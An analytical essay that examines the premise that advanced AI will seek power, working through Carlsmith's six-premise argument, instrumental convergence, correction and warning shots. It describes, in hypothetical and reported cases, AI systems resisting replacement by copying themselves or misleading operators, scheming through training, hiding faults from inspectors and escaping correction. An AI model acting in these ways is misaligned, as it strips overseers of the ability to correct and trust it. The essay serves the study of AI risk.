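# Stricter formulations of the power-seeking premise in AI risk arguments

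## The power-seeking argument and where its wording is ambiguous

The power-seeking argument is a leading argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently end human control over the future. It holds that an AI system with almost any aim would find power useful, would therefore try to get it, and would get it at humanity's expense. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and most later writers start from the version in *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2012). Opinion on the argument is badly split. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) reports that a small group regards human extinction as the default outcome, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth preparing for, and others doubt that the risk reaches even that level.

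In its simplest form the argument has four steps:

1. Capable AI agents will have goals.
2. Power helps with almost any goal.
3. So these agents will seek power.
4. So humans will lose it.

Published versions of the argument are longer. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) adds that people will want to build such systems despite the risks, that safeguards will be missing by default, and that stopping the systems once they exist will be extraordinarily difficult. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) works from a version by Joe Carlsmith with six premises. All these versions contain some form of step 3, the power-seeking premise that advanced AI systems will try to gain or keep power.

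### Goals, means and expected utility

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model that only answers questions hardly fits this definition, but it fits much better when it runs inside software that lets it make a plan, carry it out and revise it as results come in.

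A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. In this literature, an agent can "seek" something without craving it. Bostrom's example is filling out a tax return. Nobody has a drive to do it, but most people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about.

Formal work on the subject usually treats agents as expected utility maximizers. Such an agent has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

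Suppose an AI agent's only final goal is to prove a certain theorem by the end of the month, with utility 1 for a proof and 0 for none. With its present computers it has a 40% chance of success, so continuing with them has an expected utility of 0.40. It could also try to rent more computers. There is a 90% chance that the order goes through, which would raise the chance of a proof to 60%. Otherwise the agent loses some days and the chance falls to 30%. Trying to rent therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57, so the agent does it.

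A more extreme option would be for the agent to try to seize a national computing centre. If it succeeded, a proof would be 99% likely. If it failed, the staff would switch it off and no proof would appear. With a 1% chance of success, the attempt has an expected utility of about 0.01, far below that of renting. The attempt becomes the better choice only when its chance of success passes about 58%. At 70%, its expected utility is 0.69.

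Grace (2022) makes the same point about human goals in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Someone who wants a good romance would have some use for control of the universe if getting it took no effort. Because it would take effort, the idea of seeking it is laughable for nearly every human goal. Grace accepts that takeover would probably be easier for an AI system than for a person, but asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the best one. In the example, this means asking whether the chance of success is closer to 1% or 70%.

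The example also assumes that the agent values only the proof. If its utility function subtracts 0.5 for any attempt to seize the centre, the attempt is worth only 0.19 even at a 70% chance of success, and the agent again prefers to rent. Thorstad similarly says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

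### Instrumental convergence

An agent that designed drugs or traded stocks would have much the same interest in computers as the theorem prover. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

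The statement is more careful than many of the arguments people have built on it. It includes an inference from what would be useful to agents to what they are likely to pursue, and Thorstad treats these as separate claims. It covers many agents and a wide range of situations, but not all of either. Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent without an easy way to acquire resources may find that getting more is not worth the effort. An agent among rivals of similar strength faces strategic complications that Bostrom says nobody fully understands. An agent may also have reason to change its final goals, for instance so that trading partners can trust it to keep a bargain.

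The 2012 paper hardly discusses power. As Tarsney notes, it was mostly later researchers who identified power as a convergent goal, and survival, resources, information and better reasoning can nearly all count as forms of it. They can reasonably be grouped together, since each makes an agent better able to get what it wants, but "power" now covers anything from a faster processor to command of an army.

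One version of the argument concerns AI models whose goals come from training rather than from code written line by line. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes and criticises it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). In this version, a model learns to complete many kinds of task, such as writing an app or designing a drug, in many environments where gaining power helps. It generalises from them and develops either a standing tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning that leads it to seek power whenever it has a task. It then treats the real world as another such environment. Amodei objects that people mistake this vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that it rests on hidden assumptions, chiefly that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up a wide range of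 humanlike motivations from the human writing they are trained on. This is relevant to the 0.5 in the example above, because an agent with many motivations may well have some that count against seizing power, though nothing guarantees it.

### Three cases of seeking power

Three cases show how much ground the phrase "seeks power" covers.

- The budget case: an AI agent that works on theorems has a spending limit, and it uses part of the money to buy extra computing time.
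- The replacement case: the agent's operators decide to retire it and install a different system, and the agent resists, say by copying itself to another machine or by misleading the operators about the switch.
- The takeover case: a group of AI systems takes control of governments and armies, and humans cannot get it back.

The budget case resembles Bales and colleagues' illustration of instrumental convergence, in which a theorem-proving system pays for computing infrastructure or hires research assistants. That thesis directly supports the purchase, which also benefits the seller. The extra computing is useful, affordable and permitted, so an agent without unusual goals has reason to buy it and no scruple to overcome.

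The support for the claim that an agent would resist replacement is decent but conditional. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal lies in the future will often have a reason to survive to pursue it, even if it places no value on survival itself. It also has a reason to keep its final goals from being altered. But Bostrom allows that a program may care little whether one particular copy of it lasts, since software is easy to copy. If the theorem prover expects its successor to pursue the same theorem at least as well, then by this argument it has no reason to resist and perhaps a reason to help. Levinstein and Rushing similarly expect an advanced system to want its own survival or that of a successor with the same ends, at least until it has fully achieved what it wants. If the agent does resist and wins, its operators have lost control of one system, which for most systems would change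 little for the rest of humanity.

The argument for takeover relies on a more extreme kind of agent. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, a system far beyond any human in its reasoning, whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. It might cooperate with people while that served its goal, and turn on them once it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying the human species. The reasoning is sound for that agent, which has a goal that no quantity of resources exhausts, no other value that weighs against killing, and enough ability to make an attack worth attempting. Without all three, attacking may no longer have the higher expected utility. Bostrom's boldest prediction, of expansion without limit into space, concerns a superintelligence with no significant rivals.

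So the usual support fits the budget case best, but only the takeover case amounts to what step 4 asserts. A reader who accepts "AI agents will seek power" while thinking of purchases, then draws a conclusion about armies, has changed the meaning of the premise. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds a similar equivocation in the simple argument. The support concerns an agent's capacity to achieve things, but human disempowerment follows directly only if "power" means power over other people. Bales concludes that the argument is invalid when spelled out, but thinks it can be repaired by showing either that AI systems would come to dominate humans or that their growing capacity to achieve things would disempower people in some other way. Levinstein and Rushing reach a compatible conclusion, that the practical implications of instrumental convergence remain unclear as long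 as "power" is ambiguous.

### What a strict version must settle

A version of the premise precise enough to assess has to answer six questions.

- What counts as power? It might be money and computing, or political control, or whatever helps a wide variety of agents with a wide variety of aims. On the last definition step 2 is true almost by definition, as Carlsmith remarks in a passage that Tarsney quotes. The price is that nothing yet follows about whether humans lose the thing that the AI system gains.
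- How much of it do the systems seek? More money usually serves a goal better than less, so a system might not stop at a modest sum. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources in order to check, and check again, that it has made them. That holds only where the extra resources cost it nothing that matters to it.
- Over whom? An AI system might gain control over its own servers, over one company or over everybody. Even if every gain in power came at another party's expense, Bales observes, the losers could in principle be animals.
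- How many systems seek it? Bostrom's "many intelligent agents" is not a forecast about most of the systems that companies will in fact build. One system with a large enough lead might manage a takeover alone. Otherwise it would take a number of them acting together, and Bales and colleagues point out that copying software is cheap, so their population could grow quickly.
- In which circumstances? Levinstein and Rushing suggest that takeover could look attractive to an AI system if it saw humans as a threat to its survival, or if it needed great quantities of a raw material that humans need too. Elsewhere some simpler plan may do. How often real systems will meet such circumstances is a further matter of fact.
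- Does the seeking succeed? A failed coup is also power-seeking. Tarsney treats success as a separate claim, one that depends on the system having superhuman capabilities, and Thorstad writes the condition "if successful" into the premise itself.

The answers constrain one another. It hardly matters how many systems seek a small amount of computing time, but a single system that seeks control of every army in just one situation may be enough to matter, provided that it succeeds.

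### The plausibility test and the strength test

We can apply two tests to each version of the premise. The plausibility test is whether there is good reason to believe it. The strength test is whether it would lead to human disempowerment, meaning humanity's loss of power, if it were true, and what added premises that would require. "Some AI agents will buy computing time within their budgets" easily passes the plausibility test but fails the strength test on its own. "AI systems will take control of all governments and armies, and keep it" passes the strength test almost by definition, but it is hard to find reasons to believe it.

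A version of the premise that fails the plausibility test may still be true. Tarsney describes the objections of Thorstad and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, as mainly negative, because both argue that the premise lacks support but do not claim a full case against it. AI could still be dangerous even if every version failed. Amodei rejects the idea that power-seeking is inevitable, but holds that some of the strange behaviours that models develop will be coherent, persistent and destructive, and that these could endanger humanity whether or not a desire for power causes them.

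A premise that does not imply disempowerment by itself can also do so when combined with other premises. For example, the claim that some widely used AI systems will resist replacement implies disempowerment if three others are added: that their operators will be unable to overcome the resistance, that the systems will act in concert, and that armies and economies will by then run on them, so that whoever cannot replace them cannot govern. Tarsney sets out two more general additions. The first is that, before an agent is in use, nobody can be very confident that training has removed a default tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman agent that values power would pose a catastrophic danger to humanity. Tarsney gives three ways it might do so: its success in gaining power could itself disempower humanity, it could use its power for a disastrous final goal, or it could kill or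 enslave people to prevent them from threatening its power later.

Moving a claim from the premise into an addition does not make it more likely, and the addition still needs evidence. Suppose one person is 90% sure of a weak version and gives the additions it requires a 5% chance if that version is true. Another person gives a strong version only a 10% chance, and its fewer additions a 45% chance if it is true. Both arrive at a 4.5% probability that disempowerment happens this way. Knowing whether a version passes the strength test is therefore of little use without knowing which additions it required and how believable they are.

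## Carlsmith's practical power-seeking misalignment

A premise about power needs additions before it yields disempowerment, so it helps when an author writes the additions out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does this with six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware.
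2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Some APS systems would never seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, whatever inputs they met in use. Others would, but would still look attractive enough to deploy. The first kind will be much harder to build than the second.
4. Some APS systems in use will meet inputs on which they do seek power in this way, with a very large impact (he suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
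5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach.

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. His main arguments do not depend on the date. Each premise after the first is conditional on the earlier ones. Premise 3, for instance, is about how hard certain systems would be to build in a world where APS systems are feasible and people badly want them. Someone who thinks such systems are a century away can still accept it. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The same person would have to reject premise 4 in that form, because they expect no APS system to be in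 use by 2070.

Thorstad took his wording from an abridgement, which Oxford University Press published in 2025 in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Carlsmith describes it in *Shorter version of report on existential risk* as less than half the length of the original. The abridgement's third premise simply contrasts "aligned" with "misaligned" systems. The longer wording is safer, because the original report distinguishes several kinds of alignment and the argument depends on one of them.

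In this argument the power-seeking premise is spread over premises 3 and 4. The concept they share is practical power-seeking misalignment.

### The systems the argument concerns

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. The system need not match humans at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. He deliberately sets a low threshold and admits that it includes some systems that might pose little threat even in large numbers. He has not heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists.

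Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system counts as an agentic planner if it works enough like one that treating it as one gives good predictions. It does not have to maximize expected utility, as the theorem-proving agent in the earlier example did. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, counts as a planner, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes a business plan on request counts only if it does so to promote an objective of its own.

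Strategic awareness requires a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. As a rough guide, a strategically aware system could predict about as well as a human could what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

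Carlsmith includes the capability condition so that any power-seeking is worth taking seriously. He includes the other two conditions because the argument from usefulness applies only to a system that can notice that power is useful and act on it.

### From unintended behaviour to practical misalignment

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Behaviour is unintended if the system's designers did not intend it, and he assumes that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting a proper shutdown will generally count. If a trading system loses money because it misjudged a share price, the loss is unintended, but the behaviour is not misaligned because the fault lies in the system's competence rather than its objectives. The same distinction applies to an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals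 from the company.

An AI system can be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply towns A and B, but problems with its objectives lead it to supply only town A during certain kinds of storm. This could seriously harm town B, but the system is not trying to gain or keep power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to find better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted attempts to remove its control of the grid. Either would be misaligned power-seeking, which is an active effort to gain or keep power that the designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives.

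Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not try to keep that power when people intervene. He finds it much harder to see how a failure in such a system could grow to threaten everyone.

A system is fully PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if no physically possible input would lead it to misaligned power-seeking. Inputs are information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as a language model's text prompt. Changes to the system's internals do not count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if some kinds of brain surgery would make him disloyal. The range of possible inputs is still enormous, and includes a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning all striking one bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond.

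A system is practically PS-aligned if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will in fact receive. It is practically PS-misaligned if it does so on at least one. Some variants of the grid system show where the lines fall:

| What the grid system does | Classification |
|---|---|
| It cuts off town B after a mistaken forecast of demand there | Unintended, but not misaligned |
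| It cuts off town B in certain storms because its objectives neglect town B | Misaligned, but not power-seeking |
| It would also hack into other computers in one kind of storm, which never comes | Not fully PS-aligned, but practically PS-aligned |
| It has the same tendency, and that storm comes | Practically PS-misaligned |

### What the qualifiers gain

The word "practically" makes the claim about what a system will do, rather than what it could do. This matters for the strength test because a tendency to seek power disempowers people only if something triggers it. It also gives developers more ways to succeed, since they can limit a system's abilities or control its circumstances as well as work on its objectives. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor who wants money for himself. The arrangement works as long as the employer pays him, keeps him away from the company's bank account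 and can rely on the law to discourage theft. If the contractor were a much better hacker, the same precautions might fail.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) applies the point to the kind of system he finds scariest, a "schemer", which performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Even a schemer could be practically PS-aligned if its operators never let it escape.

The drawback is that practical PS-alignment depends on the conditions in which a system is used as well as on the system itself. The same software might be practically PS-aligned in a laboratory and practically PS-misaligned at a bank, and predicting which requires forecasting inputs, security and human behaviour as well as objectives. In the 2021 report, Carlsmith's best guess is that full PS-alignment will be very difficult to achieve. He finds the difficulty of practical PS-alignment harder to judge because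 it depends on these conditions.

The phrase "because of problems with their objectives" excludes power gained through incompetence. Suppose the grid system takes over a neighbouring town's supply because it misread a map. It has gained power by accident, and if its objectives are sound, it will give the supply back once someone points out the mistake. Carlsmith is worried about systems that fail while acting competently. He compares such failures to a heat-seeking missile that follows the wrong target, and contrasts them with a nuclear plant melting down.

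The word "unintended" also excludes cases in which a system seizes power because its designers told it to. An AI system that carried out a coup on a general's orders might be disastrous, but Carlsmith's argument does not cover such harms.

### Why premise 3 is a comparison

The simpler claim that practically PS-aligned systems will be hard to build has two weaknesses. First, APS systems of any kind look hard to build, and by the time somebody manages it, developers may also have learned to make them safe. Second, the difficulty of building aligned systems does not by itself lead people to use dangerous ones. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would probably not fly. Similarly, house-cleaning robots that killed cats would not sell.

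Carlsmith compares the difficulty of building safe systems only with that of building power-seeking systems that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy", because those are the ones that could tempt developers. If a safe system would take five more years to build than one that passes every test but will later seek power, a developer in a hurry has a reason to build the second, perhaps without realising what it is. Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with a genetically engineered species of chimpanzee, cleverer than humans, that will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees do not care about being helpful, and would seize power if that brought them more of what they want. Scientists might keep them safely in a laboratory for a while, but in a pandemic many people would want to use them, and politicians or companies that refused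 could lose to rivals that used them.

Carlsmith argues that the gap in difficulty should be large partly because it is easier to make a technology work than to make it work safely. An email program, for example, is easier to write than a secure one. He adds some difficulties that most technologies do not have. Developers may be unable to understand or predict a system that thinks in more sophisticated ways than they do. A system with bad objectives may have a reason to behave well in testing so that its developers deploy it. Mistakes may be hard to contain, because a system that can copy itself spreads more like an engineered virus than like the damage from a plane crash.

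These are reasonable grounds for expecting some gap, but its size is much less certain. Premise 3 is also neither necessary nor sufficient for the events in premise 4. If safe systems cost ten times as much and every developer paid, premise 3 would be true and no harm would follow. Harm could still occur with premise 3 false, if safe systems cost only slightly more and one careless developer refused to pay. Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe of this general kind could happen even if some of his premises are false, for example if a system that nobody wanted to deploy escaped. Premise 3 is therefore best treated as evidence for premise 4.

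*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces the comparison with the simpler claims that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals, and that some of these systems will seek power to achieve them. These claims are easier to check against examples, but they leave out Carlsmith's explanation of why anyone would deploy such a system.

### The link between misalignment and power-seeking

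The grid system is misaligned but does not seek power. Carlsmith expects such cases to be exceptions among advanced systems. His Instrumental Convergence hypothesis is narrower than Bostrom's. The hypothesis is that if an APS system is not fully aligned, and some of its misbehavior involves planning with strategic awareness for a bad objective, then by default it will not be fully PS-aligned either.

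The main support is again that power is useful. A system with good objectives also has reasons to gain power, but those objectives can rule out the unacceptable ways of gaining it.

Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned anything directly for handling blocks and ramps, yet both learned to control them. The hiders used blocks to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside. The experiment is only slight evidence about APS systems. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much the agents planned, and notes that the trainers were not trying to discourage them from seizing resources.

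Carlsmith presents the hypothesis as empirical and allows for possible exceptions. A system might plan for a bad objective yet never consider seeking power, because training had reinforced habits of thought that avoid such plans. He accepts that this is possible but calls it "a delicate dance", since the system would have to keep ignoring an option that it could see and that would serve its objectives. A system's objectives might also be bad in a way that power does not serve. A grid system could favour town A and still give a very low score to any plan that involved hacking, much as the penalty of 0.5 in the earlier example kept the theorem-proving agent from seizing a computing centre.

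Most humans can plan and understand power but do not devote their lives to getting it, which makes them look like a counterexample. Carlsmith answers that their behaviour depends on their circumstances. Trying to found a billion-dollar company makes little sense for most people, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This example supports Grace's point about effort, but it shows less about misaligned power-seeking, because picking up the cheque seems to break no rule and take nothing from anyone who objects. In that respect it is closer to the budget case than to the replacement case. Like Thorstad, Carlsmith also notes that ethical constraints hold people back, and an AI system with bad objectives might have none.

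Another objection is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will not share this history. Carlsmith replies that his argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on any resemblance to humans. He gives more weight to a stronger form of the objection, which is that developers will try to train power-seeking out of their systems, as evolution never did with humans, and may not find this very hard.

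Even if the hypothesis is correct, it implies only that the system is not fully PS-aligned, meaning that some physically possible input would make it seek power in misaligned ways. Premises 3 and 4 concern inputs that the system would encounter in use, so the argument also needs reasons to think that developers will fail to keep the dangerous inputs away, and Carlsmith offers several. Developers may be unable to foresee everything a system will encounter in a changing world, and the system may gain new abilities once it is in use. Giving it only short-term objectives would help, because it would have less time to acquire power and benefit from it, but people will want AI systems to do long-term work such as running factories and managing scientific projects.

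The argument also depends partly on its definitions. Carlsmith says he tried to define agentic planning and strategic awareness so that a system with both can be expected to seek power if power would promote its bad objectives and it can recognise this. Stronger definitions make this prediction safer, but make it harder to be sure that real systems will satisfy them. He warns that readers may slide between weak and strong senses of these terms, and he considers this part of the argument one of the most likely places for his abstractions to mislead. For example, someone might agree that AI systems will plan in roughly the way AlphaGo does, and then predict a grab for power that only a much more thorough planner would make.

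### When behaviour is unintended, and when objectives are to blame

Carlsmith leaves "unintended" vague. AlphaGo's designers did not foresee its every move, but they intended it to play well, so a move can be unforeseen and still intended. A harder case is a developer who thinks a system will probably seek power, does not want it to, and deploys it anyway. Carlsmith counts the power-seeking as unintended but admits that this "isn't particularly principled". In other cases, designers may have had no intention either way, for example because they never considered how a robot should react to an asteroid impact.

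The obvious replacements also have problems. "Unwanted" is too broad, since people also dislike a system's lack of ability. "Catastrophic" includes some disasters unrelated to power and excludes attempts to gain power that are dangerous only in combination.

Carlsmith also lacks a rigorous account of when to blame a system's objectives. Suppose a trading system buys a share because it wrongly expects the price to rise. Given that mistake, its designers would prefer that it were trying to lose money. In one sense, then, it was trying to do something they did not want, though it would be odd to call its objectives faulty.

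The difficulty is more serious in the replacement case. Suppose an agent copies itself to another machine before its operators can retire it. If it does this because it cares more about its project than about their wishes, the problem is with its objectives. But if it wants only what they want, and wrongly believes that they would keep it running if they understood how useful it was, the problem is with its beliefs and the behaviour is not misaligned. The operators must deal with an unauthorised copy in both cases, although it may be easier to persuade the agent to give up in the second.

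Carlsmith suggests that, if necessary, we could stop talking about alignment and look only at unintended agentic behaviour, or at catastrophic behaviour from any source. That would be enough to assess how much danger there is. It helps less in assigning a probability to premise 3, because two people could agree about everything a system will do and still disagree about whether it is practically PS-misaligned.

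### How the premise fares on the two tests

Once APS systems are in wide use, it is easy to believe that some will be practically PS-misaligned. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include making backup copies, obtaining extra computing resources and misleading people about one's goals, and a single instance on one input is enough to make a system practically PS-misaligned. An APS agent that overspends its budget by ten dollars to buy computing time, because it cares more about its theorem than about the limit, meets the definition. Premise 3 is more demanding because it requires a large gap in difficulty, and Carlsmith gave it only a 40% chance, assuming the first two premises.

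The same ten-dollar example shows that practical PS-misalignment fails the strength test on its own, because the definition has no lower limit on the power sought. Carlsmith mentions a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise remains open to human instruction. He grants that not all misaligned power-seeking is especially harmful, and says he will not try to narrow the category further. The attempt does not have to succeed either. If a laboratory notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down, it was still practically PS-misaligned.

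Premises 4 and 5 add the assumptions needed to reach disempowerment: that people will use such systems, that the systems will seek a great deal of power, and that nobody will stop them in time. The six premises together entail disempowerment, but only because premise 5 states it outright. Practical PS-misalignment makes premise 5 more likely, and how much more depends on the kind of power the systems seek.

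In the later *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith is most worried about a narrower class of systems, those that aim to cause, take part in or benefit from the disempowerment of humanity. He contrasts them with an AI system that escapes onto the internet for more freedom and resources without expecting humans to lose power. A premise restricted to the narrower class would exclude the cases of the ten dollars and the robot police officer. It would also need stronger support, because a grid system could have reasons to hack into a few computers without having reasons to overthrow anybody. And it would not cover a danger that Carlsmith still recognises, that humanity could lose power without any individual AI system aiming at it. In the 2021 report he had allowed that the misaligned power-seeking of many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe, which is a reason to count small bids for power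 and leave their combined size to a later premise.

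## Power-seeking with high impact, and the step to disempowerment

Premise 4 of Carlsmith's argument sets a minimum level of damage, which he suggests putting at more than $1 trillion. Practical PS-misalignment has no such minimum. Premise 5 concerns the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, so the argument has to move from a claim about damage in dollars to a claim about control.

### What the trillion-dollar mark measures

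For scale, Carlsmith lists the costs of some past disasters: about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, about $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. The pandemic did sixteen times as much damage as the $1 trillion threshold requires, but humans kept control of American government and industry.

An AI failure could turn out the same way. Suppose that AI systems at several large banks divert money to buy computing capacity because they prioritize their trading targets over their owners' rules. Payments stop for a month and losses reach $1.5 trillion before engineers shut down all the systems. Premise 4 would then be true, even though people would not have permanently lost power.

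People can also lose power to AI systems before anyone can point to any damage. Carlsmith notes that an AI system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Systems that did this might come to run ports, electrical grids and chip factories over ten years in which the economy grew every year. If people then found that they could not take back control, they would already have lost their power.

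Losing control of the economy could itself count as more than $1 trillion in damage, since Carlsmith offers that sum only as an example of high impact. But the $1 trillion threshold would then no longer help anyone check premise 4, because observers would first have to find out who controlled what. On a stricter reading that counts only visible damage, the quiet seizure falls outside the argument until it causes such damage, because premise 5 concerns only the power-seeking that premise 4 describes. Carlsmith treats the probability he gets from his premises as a lower bound because they miss some routes to catastrophe.

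A sum of money also doesn't show whether the cause of the damage resists attempts to stop it. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it, so a trillion dollars of damage from such a system would be more worrying than the same damage from a reactor. Premise 4 therefore has some bearing on premise 5, but Carlsmith does not think it settles the matter. He says there is "a very big difference" between about six Katrinas' worth of damage and the complete disempowerment of humanity.

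### Correction

Whether the damage leads to disempowerment depends on correction, Carlsmith's term for people noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting or keeping that power. Correction may be as easy as shutting down one program in a laboratory. It would be much harder if a system had already copied itself to an unknown number of computers around the world.

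Whether a power-seeking AI system succeeds depends on the strength of its opposition as well as its own abilities. A system that hacks better than any human may face defences that other AI systems helped to build, and outperforming the best individuals does not mean outperforming the best-equipped organisations. More computing power would let the system run more copies of itself, but chip factories cost billions of dollars. New weapons might require laboratories and physical experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. However, copies of one system may coordinate better than any human group, and they could pay, persuade or threaten people into helping them. Factories and drones would also be easier to take over if they ran with fewer human staff. Carlsmith offers such factors as illustrations, and concludes that a system that seeks power is far from certain to get and keep it.

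A serious failure would also change the conditions in which people build the next systems. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on worldwide bans. Nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and scientists have held back from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. These precedents are a good reason not to take premise 5 for granted. But a misaligned AI system, unlike a reactor, could conceal its faults from inspectors. It might behave well for years after its release because an open bid for power was not yet worth the risk. Carlsmith suggests that it might stop behaving well once the misbehaviour of other systems had disrupted society enough to improve its chances of gaining power.

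Correction could also be only partial. If people could remove a system only by shutting down the internet, they might decide to live with it and try to confine it to some limited domain. Premise 4 could then be true and premise 5 false, because humans would share power with the system but not lose all of it. Carlsmith thinks the situation would be dire by then, and he doubts it would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power and its continued presence would give it opportunities to do so.

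### Warning shots

Carlsmith expects people to catch weaker systems seeking power before stronger ones try it, because weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at judging what they can get away with. He calls these cases warning shots. An early, strategically aware agent might lie to people, break out of a contained environment or use resources without permission. Developers would learn from such failures how well their safety methods work, and earlier failures would leave more time to act on them.

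Some recent events may qualify as warning shots. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's view that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, but also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* (2026) calls it fortunate that AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because outsiders would not otherwise have learned of severe failures inside OpenAI. If so, outsiders may miss a warning shot that has no visible effects outside the company.

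Carlsmith thinks relying on warnings is too optimistic, even if progress is slow. People may recognise a problem and still be unable to solve it. They may also settle for a superficial fix. For example, penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that testers can detect. A fall in the number of warnings would not prove that systems had become safer, because more capable systems can better predict what people will notice. Carlsmith adds that the understanding a system needs to see why power is useful may be close to what it needs to avoid getting caught. In that case, visible misbehaviour might occur only for a very short time, or not at all.

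Some developers may also go ahead fully aware of the danger. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021.

Warning shots are one of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting premise 4, since people who respond well to small failures may never suffer a trillion-dollar one. Their effect on premise 5 is less clear. Premise 5 takes premise 4 as given, so a trillion-dollar failure has already happened and any smaller warnings were not enough to prevent it. One can reasonably expect the shock to bring a proper response at last, or conclude that a society that has already ignored so much will probably fail again.

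### Speed and competition

"Take-off" is the usual name for the transition from modest AI capabilities to much higher and riskier ones. It could be fast, break with past trends, or leave one developer far ahead of the rest. AI systems might also speed it up by doing AI research or improving themselves. These possibilities are separate, so progress could be fast but still follow past trends and be spread across many developers. Carlsmith assumes none of them, and thinks the risk could be serious even if none came true.

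Speed still affects the chance of correction. Fast progress leaves less time to learn from failures, and it makes a lead of a few months a bigger advantage, because the leader's systems improve more in that time. In a *Summary* of Carlsmith's argument, Riley Harris (2023) expects containment to be especially hard if capabilities rise over hours or days instead of months or years.

Competition can undermine efforts to correct problems even when there is plenty of time. The extra burden of making a system safe, which researchers call an alignment tax, puts careful developers at a disadvantage. It would do the same to people who use safe AI systems to defend against dangerous ones.

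This does not mean that every competitor must rush. In the March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. One country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose it also values extinction at 0, a world order it leads at 1, a shared order at 0.8, and an order its rival leads at 0.5.

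If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, while rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the country should rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The country therefore does best by matching its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does.

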